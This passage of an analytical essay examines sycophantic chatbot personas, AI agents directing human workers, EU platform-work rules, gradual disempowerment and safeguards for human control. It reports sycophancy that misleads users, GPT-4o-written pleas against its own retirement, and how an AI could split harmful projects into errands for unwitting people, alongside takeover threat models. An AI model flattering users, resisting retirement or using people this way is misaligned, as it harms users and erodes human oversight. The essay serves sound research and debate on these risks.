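Flattery alone might explain why people become convinced that their chatbot is conscious. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) presents a mathematical model in which a chatbot that tends to agree with its user can lead even a perfectly rational user into a false belief. Neither restricting the chatbot to true statements nor warning the user removes the danger completely. However, flattery doesn't explain why so many of the personas sound alike.

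Copying is one explanation for the resemblance. Nyx (2026), in *On Lopez's "The Rise of Parasitic AI"*, points out that the models learned from much the same text, and that users kept posting the personas' writings where other people and later models could pick them up. Nyx proposed asking older models neutral questions to see whether the same themes appeared. Lopez has done something similar. According to TechRepublic's *What Is Spiralism?* (2026), she brought out the behaviour in a small Google model whose training data ended in August 2024, months before the craze. The model can't have learned the themes from the craze, but Lopez was trying to elicit them, so this wasn't the neutral test Nyx proposed.

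In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) bred messages that would spread between AI agents, on subjects ranging from the welfare of whales to the supremacy of AI. Similar language about consciousness and resonance kept appearing, largely regardless of the subject. That suggests models associate this language with spreading ideas. If so, the mysticism would be a poor guide to any AI's goals.

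*Persona Parasitology*, a reply to Lopez, argues that the idea is what spreads and the persona is only a symptom. A persona could then be sincere about wanting friendship and still belong to a pattern that harms its users. The reply also predicts that if selection is at work, distinct strains will appear, some suited to long private relationships and others to rapid spread online. It says that if the phenomenon still looks uniform in late 2026, that would count against the theory. In August 2026, the main change TechRepublic reported was a sharp fall in posts since OpenAI retired GPT-4o in February.

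About half the accounts Lopez recorded have stopped posting about the subject, so people can leave, though some found it hard. One user believed for six months that a chatbot might be conscious, until a newer model from another company challenged the chatbot's claims.

### Serving the company or serving the AI

These people differ a good deal in what they knew and how freely they could say no.

| Who | Who set the goal? | What did they know? | Could they refuse or leave? |
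|---|---|---|---|
| Driver on an app | The platform | Whom they work for, but often not how the software judges them | Yes, at the risk of bad ratings or lost income |
| Programmer checking AI code | The employer | The purpose, but not most of what they approve | Yes, by resigning |
| TaskRabbit worker in the 2023 test | The researchers | Not that an AI was asking | Yes |
| Worker on RentAHuman | Usually a company or developer | That an agent is hiring, but perhaps not why | Yes |
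| Employee at Luna's shop | Andon Labs, with most details left to Luna | As applicants, not that Luna was an AI | Yes, by resigning |
| User spreading a persona | Disputed | That it was a chatbot, but they held false beliefs about it | Yes, though some were too caught up to want to |

None of these people fully fits the definition of an instrument, because all of them could leave, although a courier who can't afford to eat comes close. It also matters whose ends they serve. One way to tell is to ask whether their instructions would change if the company wanted something different. If Uber wanted its drivers to rest more, its engineers could rewrite the software to give them different instructions. The drivers are working for Uber's ends, and the software is how Uber manages them. The same is true of the programmer and of most people who find work on RentAHuman.

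Luna's employees are a harder case, because they carry out many decisions that no human made. But Andon Labs holds the lease and pays the wages. It wants to see how an agent behaves, and the employees serve that purpose whatever Luna decides to sell.

People spread personas without OpenAI asking them to. When the company first withdrew GPT-4o in August 2025, users campaigned until it brought the model back a few days later. One OpenAI employee found it unsettling that many of the messages pleading for GPT-4o were clearly written by GPT-4o. This is the best evidence so far of people working for something an AI wanted, but it isn't very good evidence, because people also copy chain letters, which don't have wants.

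*Immunodeficiency to Parasitic AI* replies that this makes no difference to the victim. It compares users to ants infected by a fungus that makes them climb before it sprouts from their heads, and an ant is no better off if the fungus has no mind. That is true of the ant, but the distinction makes a large difference to what people should expect next. An idea that spreads only by being copied can be easy to stop, and Papadopoulos and colleagues found that a brief warning gave their agents near-total immunity. An AI with a goal could look for a way around the warning.

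These cases show that an AI with a goal of its own would have the means to pursue it through people, though none shows an AI doing so. Someone who collects a parcel for an agent seldom knows what is in it or what it is for. The same is often true of a courier with a human client, but an agent could divide a harmful project into hundreds of errands and give each to a different person, who would be free to refuse but would see no reason to.

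### What Europe requires of automated managers

The European Union has the most detailed rules for people managed by software through an app. About 43 million people in the EU work this way, and the European Commission estimates that platforms wrongly treat one in five of them as self-employed. Under the 2024 Platform Work Directive, the law must presume that anyone whose work is controlled by a platform is an employee, unless the platform can prove otherwise.

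The directive also requires platforms to tell workers how automated systems monitor and evaluate them, and only a human may decide to suspend or dismiss someone. According to The Brussels Times' *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers’ status with sweeping new directive* (2026), workers can ask a human to review other important decisions and can contest them. Platforms must also consult workers' representatives before changing the system, and give workers a private channel to talk and organise. They may not process data about a worker's emotional or psychological state.

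Requiring a human decision helps only if the human has time to make one. A reviewer with 500 dismissals to review in an eight-hour day would have less than a minute for each and would be a reverse centaur too. The directive partly guards against this by requiring platforms to give their overseers the training and authority to override the software, and by protecting them from punishment if they do. Regulators will have to find out whether overseers use that authority. They have some experience with such cases, since the Dutch regulator fined Uber €825 million in August 2026 for dismissing drivers by automated means.

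The EU's Platform Work Directive takes effect mainly through national laws, which governments had until 2 December 2026 to pass. Only Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia did so in time, according to *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre* (Haász, 2026). Malta and Cyprus already had laws that gave platform workers an employment status, and Bulgaria, Sweden and the Czech Republic had met parts of the directive. The Czech government had published a full draft by August. In *Czech Republic progresses implementation of the Platform Work Directive*, Szabová (2026) expected most of it to apply from January 2027. Simet and Bacciarelli counted eight countries, including Germany and Denmark, that hadn't published even a draft.

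Governments that missed the deadline may be taken to the EU's Court of Justice, which fined Germany €34 million in 2025 for being late with a law to protect whistle-blowers. Even governments that met it have a lot of discretion. *A window of opportunity at risk*, an analysis of Germany's choices, notes that earlier drafts of the directive listed specific signs that a platform controls its workers, while the final text lets each country define the conditions. Some may use that discretion to do less. Stawiska (2026), in *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law*, reports unions' warnings that other countries plan to weaken their existing labour laws.

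The directive also covers only platform work. It does not help a warehouse employee whose employer times and rates her with the same kind of software. In the four European countries that the OECD surveyed, 79 per cent of managers said their firms had at least one such tool.

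## Whether people could keep the power to refuse and reverse

A courier can delete an app and a warehouse employee can resign, even if neither can easily afford to. It is less clear what a whole society could do after handing much of its work and government to AI. Its control would depend on whether it could understand what the arrangement does, refuse it, and undo it and live some other way.

People can lose all three and still be satisfied. In *An Essay Concerning Human Understanding* (1689), John Locke imagined a man who is carried in his sleep into a room with someone he longs to see, and locked in. He wakes, enjoys the company and stays willingly, unaware that he can't leave.

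Suppose a city lets an AI allocate its housing. Waiting times halve, and 90 per cent of residents approve. They may not know that the system gets this result partly by sending people with few relatives to the outskirts. They may be unable to refuse it, because every landlord now takes tenants only through the system. The city may be unable to reverse the change, because it dismissed its housing officers years ago. A satisfaction survey would not reveal any of this, so the city would learn more by running one district without the system for a month.

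Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, apply a similar standard to humanity as a whole. They call people permanently disempowered if they have lost meaningful influence over the long-term future and have no realistic way to regain it, even if they are prosperous. Delegating decisions to AI isn't enough to meet this definition, because people may still be able to overrule the AI, replace it or change the institutions that use it.

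### Why institutions serve people

Gradual disempowerment is a loss of human influence through many small delegations to AI, without any seizure of power. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that this loss could become permanent. They think economies, states and cultures serve people tolerably well partly because people steer them deliberately, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy, and partly because these systems need people to function. The second reason is easy to overlook because it has always been true.

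In the United States, about 60 per cent of national output goes to labour, and consumer spending equals about 70 per cent of output. Businesses therefore depend on people both to make things and to buy them. If AI did the work, most households would lose their main income, and businesses would have less reason to make what those households wanted.

Governments need people as taxpayers, officials and soldiers. A state funded by income tax gains from educating its workers, and a state with a human army has to worry that soldiers will refuse to fire on their neighbours. "Rentier states", which rely largely on revenue from sources such as oil, can buy the loyalty of the army and the elite and have less need to listen to everyone else. Kulveit and colleagues expect taxes on AI profits to have a similar effect, and AI police would make it easier still to ignore the public.

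The argument about culture is more speculative. An ideology that ruined its followers has usually declined along with them, which limited the harm it could do. If AI systems came to write, recommend and read most of what circulates, a harmful idea could keep spreading even if its human followers fared badly.

Kulveit and colleagues think that relying on a healthy institution to correct a failing one can move the problem instead of solving it. Suppose a government taxes AI companies and pays every citizen an income. Nobody goes hungry, but citizens now depend for their living on a state that no longer needs their work. Competition makes it hard to hold back, since a company that insists on human managers may lose to one that doesn't. This can happen even if no AI seeks power and each does exactly what its user asks.

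They call the milder outcome, in which people grow richer as their share of influence shrinks, relative disempowerment. They compare it to the situation of many Indigenous cultures in North America, which now produce more elaborate traditional art and have closer ties with one another than before, but are marginal in the countries around them. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet basic needs because AI systems outbid them for land and energy. People would notice absolute disempowerment quickly, but they might vote for relative disempowerment at every election.

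### Owners, voters and courts

One reply is that people don't need to work if they own the machines. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) describes a group of experts who expect AI to replace much or nearly all human labour but think people will stay in the economy, if only as consumers and owners of capital. Kulveit and colleagues cite a counterexample from the AI researcher Beren Millidge, that England's landed aristocrats started the Industrial Revolution in a very strong position and still lost power to entrepreneurs.

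That example supports both sides, because many aristocrats stayed rich long after they stopped running the country. Ownership may protect people's comfort better than their influence, and it does nothing for people who own very little.

Voters are a better safeguard than the comparison with oil states suggests. Rich democracies spend heavily on retired people, who no longer work but do vote. Norway was a democracy before it found oil, and it is still among the most democratic countries in the world after earning enormous sums from oil since the 1970s. Strong institutions can apparently survive this kind of wealth if they are in place first. But Norway still needs Norwegians to staff its hospitals, army and tax offices, and no state has yet been able to do without its people.

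Lawmakers could also forbid AI systems to own property, or require a human decision on important matters. Kulveit and colleagues answer that the more such a law costs, the more companies will try to evade it, and that countries without it will pull ahead. Countries do keep some costly rules, such as bans on child labour, while trading with others that enforce them poorly. But restricting AI could cost far more. Binder estimates that a fully automated economy could double its physical output every year. At that rate, a country that didn't grow for ten years would end up with about a thousandth of its rival's output. A country that adopted the law alone would come close to surrendering to its rivals, so the law would have to be international.

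Perhaps the best reply is that AI could help people keep control. An honest AI adviser far cleverer than any politician could warn voters that they were losing influence and help governments negotiate a treaty. Kulveit and colleagues themselves propose AI delegates that would argue for people's interests. But an honest adviser might also correctly tell a company that it would go bankrupt if it alone held back. Whether advisers would help depends on whether people fail to cooperate because they can't see the danger or because each gains by going ahead.

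*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises these scenarios for assuming uninterrupted technological progress. After the advances of 2026, that assumption is reasonable for the next few years, but it is much less safe over several decades, when a war or an international halt could interrupt progress.

### What studies of dependence have found

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) looked for signs that people already hand their judgement to AI. The study comes mainly from Anthropic, and two of its four authors also worked on *Gradual Disempowerment*. It used AI models to classify 1.5 million conversations on Anthropic's consumer site, Claude.ai, from 12 to 19 December 2025. The aim was to find conversations in which Claude might give the user false beliefs, make moral judgements for them, or take over decisions that depended on their values.

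Severe risks were rare. The most common, the risk of distorting the user's beliefs, appeared in 0.076 per cent of conversations, or about one in 1,300. At that rate, a chatbot that held 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 such cases daily. About 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle showed a moderate or severe risk of at least one of the three kinds, compared with under 1 per cent of those about software development.

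Some users asked Claude to write every message to a romantic interest, and it told them how many hours to wait before sending the next one. Some regretted it, writing things like "it wasn't me". The researchers found signs that users had adopted distorted beliefs in 0.048 per cent of conversations and had acted against their own values in 0.018 per cent. The true rates are probably higher, since someone who regrets a message a week later has little reason to tell the chatbot.

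The most worrying result is that, in a separate sample of over 500,000 conversations that users had rated, those with a moderate or severe risk got a larger share of thumbs-up than average. The share was above average even where users had come to believe something false, but well below average where they had acted against their values. People apparently mark a chatbot down for a result they regret but not for a false belief they still hold. A company that trained its models only on such ratings could make the problem worse. Sharma and colleagues tested a model that Anthropic uses to score answers in training and found that it neither encouraged nor discouraged the problem much.

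The risky conversations became more common in the rated sample between late 2024 and late 2025. The researchers can't say why, but the people leaving ratings may have changed. Their data cover only one company's chatbot. They also examined each conversation separately, so the study doesn't show whether heavy users could stop.

Sharma and colleagues don't count every lost skill as disempowerment. By their definition, someone who uses GPS and can't navigate by the stars isn't disempowered, because they can still see the world accurately and act on their values. That is sensible for one person, who can ask somebody else for directions. But if everyone needed the system to navigate, people couldn't switch it off safely.

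*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a Delphi study in which 272 experts judged 24 risks from AI in late 2025. In a Delphi study, experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and may then revise their answers. One of the risks was loss of human agency, which covers people delegating key decisions to AI and becoming less able to shape their own lives. Experts rated only risks they knew about, and 127 claimed expertise in this one.

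Even if governments and companies took practical, cost-effective precautions, the experts on average put the chance of a catastrophe by 2030 at 5 per cent or more for every risk. Five risks stayed above 10 per cent. Loss of agency was not among them, so its figure was between 5 and 10 per cent. One expert feared that people would depend so heavily on millions of AI agents that they could not "just turn it off".

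These figures are weak evidence about permanent loss of control, because a catastrophe could mean a million deaths, $100 billion in losses or a worldwide collapse of democracy, and people might recover from any of these. Saeri and colleagues also warn that experts who volunteer for such surveys may be unusually worried, and that specialists often give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than practised forecasters do.

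### People made to be content

The hardest case is a person whom an AI has bred, edited or raised to like the life it has planned for her. Suppose the AI chose her embryo for calm and compliance. She grows up healthy, sorts machine parts for six hours a day and has many friends. She says sincerely that she would choose the same life again.

Philosophers call a want an adaptive preference if it has been shaped to fit the limits a person lives under. Jon Elster, a Norwegian social theorist, named his book *Sour Grapes* (1983) after the fable of the fox who can't reach some grapes and decides they are sour. Elster thought such wants should count for less because they arise from a process the person doesn't control. He distinguished them from deliberate changes of character, such as a monk's effort to want fewer possessions. He also suggested, as a test, that if people want to do something and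 are free not to do it, the lack of an alternative can't explain why they want it.

The woman could pass Elster's test. If the AI opened the door and offered her a house and an income elsewhere, she might still go back to work. That would show little, because the AI chose her for a temperament that would make her stay. She also differs from the fox, who wanted the grapes before he gave up on them, because she has never wanted a different life.

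The American philosopher Martha Nussbaum would look at what the woman is able to do. In *Women and Human Development* (2000), Nussbaum describes malnourished women in a dry region of southern India who lacked reliable clean water but didn't consider their conditions unhealthy. After a government programme taught them about their situation, they began to demand better services. Nussbaum concludes that a society should give everyone certain central capabilities, whether or not they ask for them. These include health, the ability to plan one's own life and a say in politics. People may then decline to use these capabilities, as someone with plenty of food may choose to fast.

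By that standard the woman lacks something important if she can't seriously question the arrangement or help to change it. She might reply that ordinary humans can't fly and don't feel deprived, and Nussbaum uses flying as an example of harmless adaptation. But nobody made humans unable to fly so that they would be more useful. The AI made this woman content because it suited the AI, and she would feel content even if the work were slowly damaging her health. Her contentment is therefore not evidence that she is doing well, even if she is.

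A hedonist, who thinks a life is good to the extent that it feels good, would say her life is good as long as the feeling lasts. The remaining objection is that she couldn't protect that happiness. If the AI later found that anxious people sorted faster, it could make her anxious, and she would have neither the temperament nor the means to resist.

Her consent has the same weakness as her contentment, because the AI determined her answer before she was born. Doctors could ask the Dutch patient what he wanted while his brain stimulator was off, but a person designed from the start has no earlier, unaltered state in which anyone could ask her.

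Human parents also shape what their children want, and few people object when a child grows up loving the family trade. But children often rebel, and a decent upbringing leaves them able to. An AI that raised children to be content could meet the same standard if many of them left and it let them go.

### Whether she has been wronged

Derek Parfit raised a further difficulty in *Reasons and Persons*, which he called the non-identity problem. In one of his examples, a girl of fourteen decides to have a baby and gives it a poor start in life. If she had waited, she would have had a different child, from a different egg and sperm. Her actual child has a life worth living and would otherwise not have existed, so it is hard to say that her decision made the child worse off. The AI could likewise argue that the woman is glad to be alive and would never have been born if it had not selected embryos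 for compliance.

This defence works for selective breeding and for choosing among embryos, because both change who comes into existence. It works much less well if the AI edits an embryo that would have developed anyway. It doesn't work at all if the AI raises an ordinary baby to be docile, because the same child could have had a freer life.

Parfit himself responded by comparing outcomes without asking whether anyone was worse off. He thought that when the same number of people will live either way, the outcome is worse if those who live have a lower quality of life than the others would have had. But if quality of life means happiness, the outcome with the designed people could be the better one. We can use the principle to condemn the AI only if freedom is part of a good life, which is the point in dispute.

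Gregory Kavka's example of a slave child, from his paper *The Paradox of Future Individuals* (1982), is closer to the AI's case. A couple who had planned to have no children accept $50,000 to conceive a child and hand it over as a slave. The child's life will be worth living, and the child would not exist without the contract. Nearly everyone still thinks the couple act wrongly, which Kavka explains by saying that they create a person merely as a means. An AI that bred people to be useful would do much the same.

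Even if the non-identity problem excused the AI for creating the woman, it wouldn't excuse keeping her. Once she exists, the AI can educate her, give her a say and let her leave, or it can refuse, and either choice affects the same person. Likewise, the slaveholder can't justify keeping the child by pointing out that the child wouldn't exist without the sale.

### What permanence does to the odds

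Small risks of permanent loss add up. Assume, purely for illustration, a 5 per cent chance in each decade that people lose control for good. The chance that they still have it after 200 years, or twenty decades, is:

0.95^20 = 0.36

If the risk of losing control were 5 per cent per decade, people would have about a 36 per cent chance of still being in control after 200 years, and the chance would fall below half after about 135 years. To have a 90 per cent chance of keeping control for 200 years, they would have to hold that risk to about half a per cent per decade.

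The result changes a great deal if people can sometimes win control back. For each decade, the calculation becomes:

chance of control next decade = (1 − loss rate) × chance now + recovery rate × (1 − chance now)

| Chance per decade of regaining lost control | In control after 200 years, with a 5% loss rate | In control after 200 years, with a 1% loss rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36% | 82% |
| 10% | 68% | 92% |
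| 50% | 91% | 98% |

People do better with a 5 per cent chance of losing control each decade and an even chance of recovering it than with a 1 per cent chance of losing it and no chance of recovery. Making mistakes reversible can therefore help more than making them a fifth as likely. The table is too optimistic in one respect, because recovery probably gets harder the longer people have been without control. It also uses the same risk for every decade, although the risk might be highest while institutions are still adapting to AI.

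A hospital that lets an AI read its scans but keeps its radiologists can go back to the old method within a day. If it dismisses them, it can probably rehire some within a year. If every hospital stops training radiologists, then in forty years almost nobody will be able to read a scan. Training a new generation will then take more than a decade and need teachers who no longer exist. Patients might be satisfied throughout, and each hospital's decision might look reasonable at the time.

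Changing people's temperament is harder to reverse than any of this. A laboratory could store unedited genomes for centuries at little cost, but somebody would have to want to use them, and the only people in a position to end the arrangement would have been bred to accept it.

### Safeguards

Most proposals protect one or two of the three abilities.

| Safeguard | What it mainly protects | How it could fail |
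|---|---|---|
| Published measures of AI's share of income and decisions | Understanding | People see the figures and do nothing |
| A right to live unenhanced | Refusal | Jobs and services come to require enhancement anyway |
| Human control over human births | Refusal and reversal | Most parents follow the same AI's advice |
| Human control over the copying of AI | Reversal | A single country or company breaks the rule |
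| Regular trials without the AI | Reversal | Each trial costs money, so people stop holding them |

A right to live unenhanced would do little if it only stopped governments from forcing implants on people. People without implants would also need to be able to find work, see a doctor and deal with a tax office. The Amish show that a minority can refuse much of modern technology for generations, though they depend partly on the tolerance of the society around them. In 1972 the US Supreme Court allowed Amish parents to take their children out of school after the eighth grade. The ruling protected the parents' power to refuse but arguably left the children less able to choose a different life. A right to live unenhanced would raise the same problem, because parents would exercise it for their children.

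Control over births would have to include the advice parents get. Suppose the law leaves every choice of embryo to the parents, and 95 per cent of them accept the first embryo on an AI's list. Whoever sets the ranking then has most of the influence over the next generation, although no parent has lost any legal right. Governments could require several independent rankings, or forbid companies to rank embryos by temperament. Szathmáry's demand for complete human control over the reproduction of AI is easier to state as a rule, but it may be harder to enforce, since someone can copy software in minutes and hide it.

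Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking how many major corporate decisions AI systems make, taxing AI revenue progressively, and limiting what AI can own. They expect the limits on AI to be mostly stopgaps, and say nobody yet has a concrete, plausible plan for preventing gradual disempowerment.

On 30 November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. In the announcement, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, the Prime Minister's Office said Britain would use its 2027 presidency of the G20 to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, independent checks, beneficial use, and the disclosure of risks and incidents. Countries acting alone can't replace an international agreement of this kind. Disclosure and independent checks would help people understand what AI systems do, and oversight could help them refuse.

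However, the G20 can't make law, and Burnham has indicated that international principles should come before a dedicated British AI bill, according to *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation*, a Business Quarter report from December 2026. Governments could also easily promise human oversight without practising it. They could make the promise testable by agreeing to run an important public service without AI for a few days each year and to publish what went wrong.
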